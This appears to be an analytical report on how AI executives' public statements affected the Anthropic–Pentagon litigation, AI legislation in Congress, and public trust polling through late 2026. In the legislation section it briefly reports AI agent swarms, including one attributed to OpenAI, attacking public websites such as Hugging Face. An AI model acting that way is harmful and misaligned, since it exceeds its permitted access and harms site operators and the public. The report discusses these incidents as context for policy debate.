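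### Where the two courts part

Judge Lin put the final burden of proof on the government, and the D.C. Circuit put it on Anthropic. When a company announces a refusal and a criticism together, the side with that burden is likely to lose, because nobody can observe what the Pentagon would have done if the company had refused without public criticism.

The judges also focused on different speech. Judge Katsas wrote mainly about Anthropic's general advocacy of limits on AI, which the Pentagon had tolerated for years. Judge Lin was more concerned with Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon's position in early 2026. An official can tolerate a supplier's essays about the future of AI but still resent the supplier for embarrassing him in the newspapers during a negotiation. The years of tolerance are therefore good evidence against retaliation for Anthropic's general views, but much weaker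 evidence against retaliation for the later criticism.

The courts were also reviewing different actions. Judge Lin was asked to block the orders that Trump and Hegseth had posted, so she had to judge the language of the posts themselves. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing a formal exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, and Hegseth's post was only evidence of his reasons for that exclusion.

In defining a supply chain risk, section 3252 refers to an "adversary" who may "subvert" a system, while section 4713 refers to "any person" who may "manipulate" one. This difference may explain why Amodei's public remarks mattered more in California. To fit Anthropic into section 3252, the government had to portray it as hostile, and its main evidence was the company's public statements. Under section 4713, the majority could rely largely on how Claude works and what its restrictions had already done.

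Critics think the majority read section 4713 too broadly. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling, although Congress had described the threats it was worried about. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now face more uncertainty about what could count as a supply chain risk.

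The courts also disagreed about how far to trust the Pentagon. Judge Lin accepted that she owed it deference on national security but checked its fears against the evidence. At the D.C. Circuit hearing, Judges Katsas and Rao asked whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Their ruling left it to him to balance the risks of a new technology.

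An Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in an overseas military operation while talking to a software supplier. The D.C. Circuit majority saw this as a dispute that had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Judge Lin noted that the record didn't explain what the executive was worried about, that Anthropic had done nothing to stop the operation, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection. The question gave the Pentagon some reason for doubt, but the judges differed over how much doubt Hegseth needed before he could act.

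The courts split on notice for a similar reason. Hegseth acted without first giving Anthropic a chance to answer the accusation. Judge Lin found no emergency that could excuse this and held that Hegseth had violated the company's right to due process. The D.C. Circuit majority found it enough that the Pentagon had told Anthropic promptly afterwards and then let it contest the decision.

### The best case for each side

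The government can reasonably argue that an army shouldn't depend on a tool whose maker may object to how it is used. The America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, while 15 supported Anthropic. The institute argues that a supplier who can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage. The government also told Judge Lin that it feared Anthropic had built undisclosed limits into Claude to serve the company's private morality, according to Lawfare. Testing might miss such limits if they appeared only in rare situations.

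The government's best evidence that it did not punish Anthropic for its speech is the meeting of 24 February. Hegseth described nearly the whole punishment to Amodei that day, including the ban across other agencies, and threatened to impose it if Anthropic rejected the clause. Amodei published his refusal two days later, so his statement was probably not decisive, though it may have affected the tone of the posts that followed. It is also hard to believe that Hegseth would have designated Anthropic on 27 February if Amodei had signed that morning.

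Anthropic's best argument is that the punishment doesn't fit a contract dispute. A customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can buy from another, and Hegseth had told Amodei that he had many other suppliers. Instead, officials used laws meant to stop sabotage, and Trump extended the ban to agencies that have nothing to do with war. Michael, who was supposed to be assessing a technical risk, gave the company's conduct in the press as one reason the risk had grown. The 24 February meeting is less helpful to the government than it looks, because the essay, the interview and weeks of news coverage all came before it.

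Another possible explanation, which neither court adopted, is that officials were trying to pressure Anthropic into signing and to warn other suppliers against making similar demands. This would explain why Hegseth set a deadline and threatened two contradictory measures, and why Michael was still exchanging drafts on 4 March. If so, the designation was mainly a bargaining tactic rather than a punishment for speech or an honest response to fear of sabotage. That would weaken Anthropic's First Amendment claim but strengthen its argument that officials had misused the statutes. Under Judge Henderson's approach, a court that finds an exclusion unauthorised doesn't need to know why officials wanted it.

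### Rehearing and appeal

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argues that the majority gave the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without requiring evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argues that the ruling conflicts with Judge Lin's and that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required.

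The court had not decided whether to take the case by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch. Those cases show that the court is willing to do this but not how often it refuses, and rehearings by a full appeals court are rare.

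The California case could also continue on appeal. Judge Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions in March, and the government appealed to the Ninth Circuit in April. Both sides then agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Associated Press' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported in August that the government would probably fight her final ruling too, but no appeal against it is known. The Ninth Circuit would normally apply the same retaliation test that she did, so the government would again have to prove that it would have punished Anthropic just as severely if the company had stayed silent.

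For now, each side has part of what it wanted. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own supply chain under section 4713, and Judge Lin's ruling doesn't require it to buy anything from Anthropic. But the ruling bars the agencies she found liable from enforcing Trump's government-wide ban, and it bars Hegseth from ordering military contractors to stop doing business with the company.

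## Legislation: how remarks are used for and against new rules

Congress wrote both supply chain laws at issue in Anthropic's dispute before Claude existed. Since 2023 it has been discussing laws specifically for AI, and executives' remarks often come up. Legislators and officials use these remarks to put a subject on the agenda, argue for a particular clause, discredit the speaker, or make a company state its position.

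The effect of a remark is harder to judge in legislation than in court, because a senator can vote for a bill without giving a reason. Some bills begin with findings, a list of Congress's reasons for acting, and a remark that appeared there would clearly be one Congress relied on. Otherwise, outsiders have to infer a remark's influence from speeches, letters and the order of events.

### Altman's old warning at the 2023 hearing

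Sam Altman's public warnings about AI helped get him invited to testify to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, according to its chairman, Richard Blumenthal. At the hearing on 16 May 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Blumenthal praised Altman for calling attention to AI's pitfalls as well as its promise, and told him "that's the reason why we wanted you to be here today" (official transcript, Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2024).

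Blumenthal then quoted a 2015 line in which Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs", which was Blumenthal's own biggest nightmare. Altman had meant that such a machine might kill everyone, but he answered the question about jobs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside him, pointed out that Altman still hadn't named his worst fear. Altman then said that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world", without mentioning extinction.

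Altman's line was eight years old by the time of the hearing and probably did little to put AI on the Senate's agenda. ChatGPT's popularity is a much better explanation. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said that a year earlier "we couldn't have had this hearing" because the technology hadn't yet come to wide public attention. Altman's warnings may still have affected who was called to testify.

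Altman's testimony was more useful to senators than his old post. He suggested that the government might license and test models above a certain level of capability. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether AI tools should need a licence, he said, "Yes. We've been calling for this." He also agreed that an agency should be able to take a licence away. Blumenthal and Hawley included licensing in a legislative framework that September, but Congress didn't enact it.

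In 2025, Senator Ted Cruz asked Altman at another hearing how harmful it would be to adopt a heavy-handed European system of prior approval, and Altman said it would be "disastrous". Cruz's question invited that answer, and a person can favour a narrow licence for the most powerful models while opposing broad prior approval. Still, Altman had clearly become less keen on licensing. A senator who had cited his support for it two years earlier would have found opponents quoting him too.

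### A podcast answer about Section 230

At the 2023 hearing, Senator Dick Durbin also used an informal remark to argue for a particular rule. Section 230 of a 1996 law protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Altman had agreed with the podcast host Kara Swisher that this protection doesn't apply to generative AI, and that developers such as OpenAI shouldn't have full immunity for harms their products cause. Durbin reminded him of this because he thought Congress had been too generous to social media companies and didn't want to repeat the mistake.

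Altman was more careful with the senators than he had been with Swisher. He told Durbin that he didn't yet know the right answer, and that users and the businesses building on OpenAI's models bear responsibility too. When Graham pressed him on whether OpenAI claimed any protection like Section 230, Altman replied, "No, I don't think we're saying anything like that." His podcast answer had led to sworn testimony, which is more useful to legislators and harder to disown. Even so, OpenAI reportedly cited Section 230 as one of its defences in its November 2025 answer to the Raine family's lawsuit.

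A month after the hearing, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill to deny AI companies Section 230 protection. Cruz blocked it that December, when Hawley tried to pass it without a formal vote. The podcast remark may have made the bill easier to defend, since the industry's best-known executive had seemed to agree with its aim. Durbin relied on the remark in his argument, but the two sponsors would very likely have introduced the bill without it. Blumenthal had named Section 230 as a past mistake in his opening statement, before Durbin mentioned the podcast.

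### Altman's threat to leave Europe

Eight days after asking the Senate for regulation, Altman said in London that the European Union's draft AI Act was "over-regulating". In April, EU lawmakers had added rules for companies that build the large models behind products like ChatGPT, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman says OpenAI has no plans to leave the EU* (2023). Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Altman backtracks after threatening to exit Europe over overregulation concerns* quotes the rest of his remark: "If we can comply, we will, and if we can't, we'll cease operating." He added that OpenAI would try to comply, but that there were technical limits.

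European politicians took this as a threat. Kim van Sparrentak, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the law, said lawmakers wouldn't let American companies "blackmail" them, as The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman sees EU exit an option* (2023) reported. On 26 May Altman wrote that OpenAI was excited to keep operating in Europe and "of course" had no plans to leave.

The Decoder wrote that he had only stated the obvious, because a company that can't obey a law has to leave, and OpenAI was never going to leave Google a market of more than 500 million people. That is a fair reading of his whole answer. It also means the remark was useless as a threat, because nobody who thought about it for long would have believed that OpenAI wanted to leave.

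OpenAI had made a more practical request in private. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that the company had argued, in a paper sent to EU officials the previous year, that a general-purpose system such as GPT-3 was not in itself high-risk, a category that carries some of the Act's heaviest duties. The version Parliament approved that June didn't automatically put general-purpose models in that category, though it gave their makers separate duties. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for a similar result, so OpenAI's paper may not have been decisive either. But lobbying explains the wording far better than a remark Altman withdrew within two days.

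Sam Altman's 2023 remark that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the EU AI Act had no clear result except that he later clarified it. The Act became law in 2024 with rules for general-purpose models, and OpenAI still operates in Europe.

### Friar's "backstop"

Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, caused a similar scramble in Washington on 5 November 2025. Asked at a Wall Street Journal conference how to pay for data centres, she said the government could "backstop the guarantee that allows the financing to happen", according to Tangermann in *Trump Admin Says It's Not Bailing Out the AI Industry*. She said a federal guarantee could lower the cost of borrowing and let the company take on more debt against its equity, Storyboard18 reported.

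Suppose a bank will lend $60 million towards a $100 million data centre. If the government promises to cover the bank's losses, the bank might lend $80 million at a lower rate. OpenAI would then need $20 million of its own money instead of $40 million, and taxpayers would pay if it couldn't repay the loan. Many people thought Friar was asking for a bailout in advance, and a guarantee is close to that.

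She soon wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop for its infrastructure commitments and that her wording had "muddied the point". David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said there would be "no federal bailout for AI" and that if one company failed, others would replace it. By 7 November unnamed officials were saying the administration had no plans to consider a backstop, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

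Friar's remark almost certainly prompted those statements, because officials had no other obvious reason to rule out a bailout that week. The remark is much less likely to have changed policy. There is no good evidence that the administration had been about to offer a guarantee, and Albergotti (2025) argued in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout* that the technology industry has no equivalent of a bank that is too big to fail.

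On 18 November, after the clarifications, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, to ask about any plans to support AI companies with public money. "We have seen this before," she wrote of companies that borrow heavily, bet badly and then demand a rescue, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Presses Trump Administration on Plans to Prop Up OpenAI* (2025). She didn't have to depend on Friar's choice of words, since her letter begins with OpenAI's public campaign for the government to help by "de-risking" the industry's expansion, including through wider tax incentives and loan guarantees (Senate Banking Committee, 2025).

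Friar took back her clumsy wording, but OpenAI was still lobbying for government help, which gave Warren a better reason to keep asking questions than the remark did. In January 2026, Warren accepted that tax credits and loan guarantees can be useful but accused OpenAI of "privatizing profits" while the public bore the risk (Senator Warren's office, 2026).

### Clark's essay and Sacks's charge

Sacks had attacked Anthropic a few weeks before he answered Friar. On 13 October 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about his fears about the technology. Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation* quotes him as writing, "What we are dealing with is a real and mysterious creature ..." Sacks replied the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called it "principally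 responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups, according to Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

Regulatory capture usually means that an industry has gained control of the agency that regulates it. But Sacks meant that Anthropic was using fear to get rules that would hold back smaller competitors. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has made a similar allegation about AI companies in general. Companies sometimes do this, and Anthropic, the only major AI developer to endorse California's SB 53, was certainly trying to influence the law.

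Amodei replied for Anthropic a week later. He wrote that start-ups were among the company's most important customers, so harming them made no sense for Anthropic, and that SB 53 exempts smaller companies from its main requirements. He added that Anthropic would prefer a single federal standard. The exemption is a good answer to the complaint about start-ups, but it doesn't fully answer the suspicion of self-interest. A law that requires what Anthropic already does is cheaper for Anthropic to follow than for a large rival that does none of it.

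The essay itself is weak evidence of a lobbying plan. Clark first delivered it as a speech at an AI safety conference in Berkeley. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, whose reporter was in the audience, says it sounded like a technologist's genuine doubts about his own products. The article adds that a truly sophisticated strategy probably wouldn't make an enemy of the federal government. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) calls the charge a "convenient line" for people who want AI to advance faster.

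Marcus had attacked OpenAI's credibility in a fairer way at the 2023 hearing. He read out its founding promise to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", then said it had become largely beholden to Microsoft. Senators could check that argument by comparing OpenAI's promise with its conduct. Sacks attacked Clark's motives, which nobody outside Anthropic can check. Even if Sacks was right about them, Clark's warning about the technology could still be true.

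Sacks's attack on Clark's essay had little visible effect on legislation. California's governor had signed SB 53 two weeks earlier, and Republicans in Congress had tried to block state AI laws that summer, before Clark gave the speech. But the accusation of regulatory capture was easy to reuse. In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker said on Sacks's podcast that "multiple people I trust" had told him Amodei had boasted that Anthropic might one day be the world's only private company. Sacks, who had left his White House job by then, called this hubristic and repeated the accusation, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). Amodei responded on X. A lawyer would have struggled to introduce the boast in court because Baker hadn't heard it himself, but Sacks could still use it in a political argument.

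### The slowdown calls of September 2026

In June 2026 Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello (Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*). On 12 September he tried to hurry them with another essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He warned that within six to twelve months, a swarm of AI agents working together could take over the internet if it were more capable than the OpenAI swarm behind that summer's attack on Hugging Face. He proposed a three-part plan to slow the industry down and said that Anthropic would take the first step alone (Franzen, 2026, in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'*). Altman also called for a slowdown, as Berkowitz (2026) reported the same day in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*.

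Congress was already alarmed when Amodei's essay appeared. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic after four months and given up his shares, wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Several current employees publicly agreed with him. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action within three days. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that a bipartisan group of senators was preparing a safety bill. Amodei's essay therefore can't have started the push for action, though it may have kept it going.

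The employees weren't company leaders, which may have made them more persuasive. Coxon had made a sacrifice to speak, and Sacks's charge of commercial self-interest fits him badly. But a senior Democrat on one committee told Solender anonymously that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility.

Supporters of new laws mostly gave the summer's incidents as their reason. Hawley and Blumenthal asked for a vote on a bill, first introduced in 2025, that would have the Energy Department test advanced AI. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that they wrote that "recent incidents of rogue AI agent swarms hacking into public websites" had removed any lingering doubts. In a letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups cited the incidents and "multiple whistleblower accounts" and asked for binding safety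 standards set by the government.

Senator Maria Cantwell came closer to relying on the executives. According to *Sen. Maria Cantwell warns of autonomous AI 'swarms'* (Schlosser, 2026), she spoke of the danger of autonomous AI swarms and cited the industry's warnings and recent security breaches. She also said that Congress had "lost three years" on independent safety testing. When Blumenthal asked about independent testing labs at the May 2023 hearing, Altman called them a great idea.

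Opponents used the calls for a slowdown as an argument against legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that the companies didn't need the government to make them slow down, and said, "If they want to slow it down, they should," according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Trump asked on Truth Social when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". He called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax.

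Johnson's answer misses the main difficulty, which is that a company that slows down alone may lose to one that doesn't. An executive can therefore sincerely want a rule that binds everyone and still be unwilling to stop first. Trump's suspicion is more reasonable, because executives do often have selfish reasons for asking for regulation. But he partly answered it himself, since companies would have little selfish reason to ask for a rule that would bankrupt them.

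PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the executives' warnings as running into "political intransigence". The House also had only a few working days left before a six-week break for the midterm elections. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, including one that would require outside audits, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. The warnings had made AI safety harder to ignore, but they had not led Johnson to schedule a vote.

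### The bills of December 2026

By early December members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on the most advanced AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, but none has become law.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least demanding of these proposals and sets no binding safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Altman supported a similar licence in 2023, but in 2025 he called a similar approval requirement disastrous. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast AI capabilities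 grow.

Of the provisions in the three bills, that last power comes closest to Amodei's call for a slower pace. The resemblance doesn't show that he inspired it, because safety advocates had been asking for limits on AI development for years, and Senator Bernie Sanders had promised a bill to pause advanced AI before Amodei's essay appeared. A finding or a sponsor's statement citing the essay would be much better evidence of his influence.

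Other influences on the FRONTIER Act are clearer. Trahan and a Republican, Jay Obernolte, already had a draft in June, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), so the September warnings didn't produce it. Some safety advocates and Democrats disliked that draft because it would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. In September the coalition wrote to Senate leaders that Congress shouldn't trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones. The revised bill no longer overrides stronger state laws. The advocates' pressure and the Democrats' midterm victory explain that change better than anything an AI executive said.

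Anthropic had meanwhile been circulating its own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably likely to make stopping the release of a dangerous model harder than it already was. Hashim wants strong regulation, and Anthropic may have believed that only a modest bill could pass. Still, a legislator who had read Amodei's essay in September would have expected something tougher. The draft was a better guide than the essay to which rules Anthropic would actively support, because it contained clauses that Congress could enact.

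The Trump administration has also moved further than its September rhetoric suggested. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise how the administration currently approves new models, and that a White House group called the SI Force has given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Most bills still need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump could veto any of the three.

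## Public trust: what backlash, surveys and experiments show

A loss of trust leaves fewer records than a lawsuit or a bill, because customers can stop trusting an AI company without filing a complaint or giving a reason. Since 2024, Sam Altman has twice had to backtrack in public when awkward facts came out after a remark, and Dario Amodei has had to deny that he wants people to surrender their free will to machines. Good data on how customers behaved afterward exist for only one of these episodes.

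### Altman's post about exit agreements

On 17 May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing the OpenAI equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left without signing, said his equity was about 85 percent of his family's wealth.

Altman replied on X the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that the exit documents should not have contained the threat. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

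Four days later Vox published company documents that made this hard to believe. The papers that set up the entity holding employees' equity gave OpenAI broad power to take it back, and Altman had signed them in April 2023. Chief executives sign many documents, so his signature doesn't prove that he read the clauses, but it does show that he had the chance to know about them. Musk later gave a similar excuse in court about a four-page term sheet.

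OpenAI then told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, and released most of them from the promise. Piper's reporting and the documents probably did more to bring about this change than Altman's post. The post may have helped a little, since OpenAI would have found it hard to keep a threat its chief executive had just disowned.

Nobody knows how the episode affected public trust. Two leaders of OpenAI's safety work, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned that week, and Scarlett Johansson made her complaint about ChatGPT's voice two days after Altman's post. If a poll at the end of May had found a fall in trust, it would not have shown which of the three events caused it.

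### The Pentagon contract and the uninstalls

On 27 February 2026, the day the government announced its ban on Anthropic, Altman said OpenAI would supply its models for the Pentagon's classified work. He defended the deal by saying the Pentagon had accepted OpenAI's principles on domestic mass surveillance and the use of force. Critics objected that the contract still allowed all lawful uses, much as the clause Anthropic had refused would have.

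Altman made a concession the following Monday. According to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*, he said OpenAI would amend the contract and that the Pentagon would not use its systems for domestic surveillance of US citizens. Anyone who had read Friday's announcement would have thought the contract already settled the question of surveillance, though OpenAI could say the amendment only spelled out what both sides had meant.

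He also admitted that OpenAI shouldn't have rushed the announcement. He wrote that he had been trying to calm the dispute, but "it just looked opportunistic and sloppy", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. He was apologizing for the deal's timing and appearance, and did not say that making it had been wrong.

Customers had started leaving before he apologised. Sensor Tower (2026), a firm that tracks app use, found that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295 percent on Saturday 28 February. One-star reviews in Apple's store rose 775 percent that day and doubled again on Sunday. These percentages are large partly because the starting numbers were small. If one user in a thousand deletes the app on a normal day, a 295 percent rise means that about four in a thousand did so that Saturday.

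Claude reached the top of Apple's chart, but most of its climb came before the contract. It rose from 124th on 28 January to somewhere in the twenties by 22 February. Anthropic also ran a Super Bowl advertisement in February.

Figures for daily use give a better idea of how long the effect lasted. *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), from Apptopia, another app-tracking firm, put Claude's share of daily users among the top seven chatbot apps at about 4 percent in February and 10 percent in March. ChatGPT's share fell to 38.7 percent in March, but this was its fourth monthly fall in a row, and the share had been nearly 52 percent six months earlier. Fortune (2026) had reported in early February, three weeks before the contract, that ChatGPT was losing ground to Google's Gemini. ChatGPT's downloads still rose 8 percent in March.

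ChatGPT was already losing share before the backlash. Its share fell from about 52 percent in September to 45.3 percent in January, or about 1.7 points a month. At that rate it would have reached roughly 40 percent in April. It was actually 38.1 percent, according to the May edition of Apptopia's brief, so the contract may have reduced ChatGPT's share by about two points beyond the existing trend. Claude's share rose from 1.5 to 13.1 percent between January and April. Even if every point ChatGPT lost went to Claude, more than a third of Claude's gain came from somewhere else.

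Other measures conflict on what happened next. TechRadar (2026) reported that Claude's share of the visits chatbots send to other websites more than doubled in March, then slipped from 2.91 to 2.66 percent in April. This share can fall while daily use grows, because many people use a chatbot without clicking links. Futurism reported that ChatGPT uninstalls were up 413 percent year over year in March and 132 percent in April. Altman's correction may have helped, or the angriest customers may have already left.

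All of this is evidence that OpenAI lost some customers because of the contract, but it is much weaker evidence that Altman's remarks drove any away. Customers who objected to military work would probably have left whatever he said about it, and those who admired Anthropic's refusal might have switched even if OpenAI had never signed anything.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

Altman and Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, both publicly supported human control in November 2026, without naming Anthropic. At the New York Times's DealBook conference, Altman called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). He also said that offering people a cure for cancer in exchange for all their control over the future was "a terrible sales pitch". On 22 November, Wang posted that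 people should not be "okay with a 'handover' of society to AI".

Three days later, the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Its sources on Anthropic's internal discussions were anonymous, but it also quoted Amodei's public remarks. He told the New York Times in February that people would "really want to turn it over" to AI when lives or safety were at stake. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead research groups and give people orders. In an essay that year, he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people.

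Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He called handing government to AI a terrible idea, but said he had mixed views on letting it drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*).

That distinction accounts for most of his earlier remarks. A car that brakes better than its driver is a life-critical case, and a research group is not a government. The essay is harder to reconcile with the distinction, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. However, he had offered the idea as one possibility and said that the AI's judgements could derive from human values. Mills also reported him saying there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people make worse decisions. This was probably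 his best defence, but according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), he didn't address his previous remarks on the subject.

He instead attacked his rivals for "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", writing that they repeat slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, agreed with him about the slogans. The complaint is reasonable, but critics can make a similar one about Anthropic. Amodei wrote that society may want limits on AI that builds its own successors, while Anthropic said in its share filing that each Claude model speeds up work on the next. The two statements are compatible because he objected only to Claude doing this fully autonomously, but he didn't say where the limits should be.

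Axios stood by its report. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, noted that Anthropic's shares dipped below their first-day price that Wednesday, during an already rocky debut. The controversy may not have caused the dip, since the shares had closed below the offering price the day before her report and reached a record eight days after it. No known survey measured whether people thought less of Amodei, Altman or Wang.

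### What people say about companies and their leaders

The best evidence on trust in AI companies comes from Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults with a margin of error of 1.6 points. In February 2026, just before OpenAI's Pentagon contract, Pew asked how much confidence people had in US companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly". Fifty-nine percent had little or no confidence, including 38 percent who answered "not too much" and 21 percent who answered "none". Only 8 percent had a great deal or quite a bit.

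The total had also been 59 percent in August 2024. Over the next eighteen months, the share of people who had heard a lot about AI rose from 40 to 48 percent, and AI executives gave many interviews. If their remarks changed trust in the industry, the changes roughly cancelled out. Meanwhile, the share of people with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI rose from 62 to 67 percent.

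Later surveys used different questions, so they can't extend this trend. *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (Ludwig, 2026) reported that 33 percent of US adults told Pew in November that they had confidence in tech leaders to act in the public's interests, fewer than for any other group in the survey. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) described a University of Southern California survey of 2,980 Americans in October. In that survey, 71 percent didn't trust big tech companies "at all" to do what is best for society when developing data centres, and 76 percent said the government was doing too little to regulate AI, as did 68 percent of Republicans. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that most people in Britain also view AI firms negatively, though they think much worse of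 tobacco and gambling firms.

The wording of survey questions about AI makes a large difference to the results. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found that many people choose a middle answer when they can. In a recent Pew survey, 37 percent chose the middle answer, 52 percent were more concerned than excited about AI, and 9 percent were more excited than concerned. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys.

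Survey questions about named leaders are especially sensitive to wording because many people don't know who the leaders are. In April 2026, 18 percent of US adults viewed Altman favourably, 28 percent viewed him unfavourably, 24 percent were neutral and 31 percent weren't familiar with him, according to Verasight's *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026).

In August, pollsters for CNBC asked more than 1,000 people aged 18 to 34, "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?", apparently without offering an "unsure" option. For Altman, 31 percent answered "trust" and 69 percent "don't trust", according to Wilkins (2026), in *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately*. Microsoft's Satya Nadella had the highest trust at 35 percent, while Musk had 30 percent and Amodei 24 percent, as TechSpot's *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least* (2026) reported.

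Amodei's low score probably reflects obscurity as much as dislike, since people asked whether they trust a stranger with a dangerous technology will sensibly say no. *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (Alvarez, Clark and Halsey, 2026) found that in March, even after weeks of news about the Pentagon dispute, only 47 percent of registered voters had heard of Anthropic, compared with 74 percent for OpenAI.

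Anthropic did much better in the Axios Harris Poll 100, a reputation ranking of highly visible US companies. Axios (2026) reported in May that Anthropic ranked 15th and OpenAI 68th. OpenAI's score was 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, up from a gap of one point in 2024, while Anthropic's gap was one point. The ranking and the CNBC poll surveyed different people with different questions, and several incidents involving AI agents happened between them. Comparing them doesn't show that Anthropic's reputation collapsed over the summer.

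### A four-point rise in favourability

Americans viewed AI more favourably in early October 2026 than in September, despite the September warnings from Jacob Coxon and then from Amodei. *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), from the progressive polling group Navigator Research, reports that the share with a favourable view rose from 42 to 46 percent between the group's September survey and its next one, on 1–5 October. The unfavourable share fell from 51 to 45 percent.

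Sampling error alone might explain the rise in the favourable share from 42 to 46 percent. The 95 percent margin of error for a share *p* among *n* people is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If each survey had 1,000 respondents, a common size for such polls, that margin is about 3.1 points for both shares. The margin for the difference between them is larger, √(3.1² + 3.1²) or about 4.4 points, because both surveys have sampling error. The true change could therefore lie anywhere from a fall of 0.4 points to a rise of 8.4.

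The six-point fall in the unfavourable share is just outside the same margin, so opinion probably did improve. But pollsters weight their samples to match the population, which usually widens the margin and could put the fall inside it.

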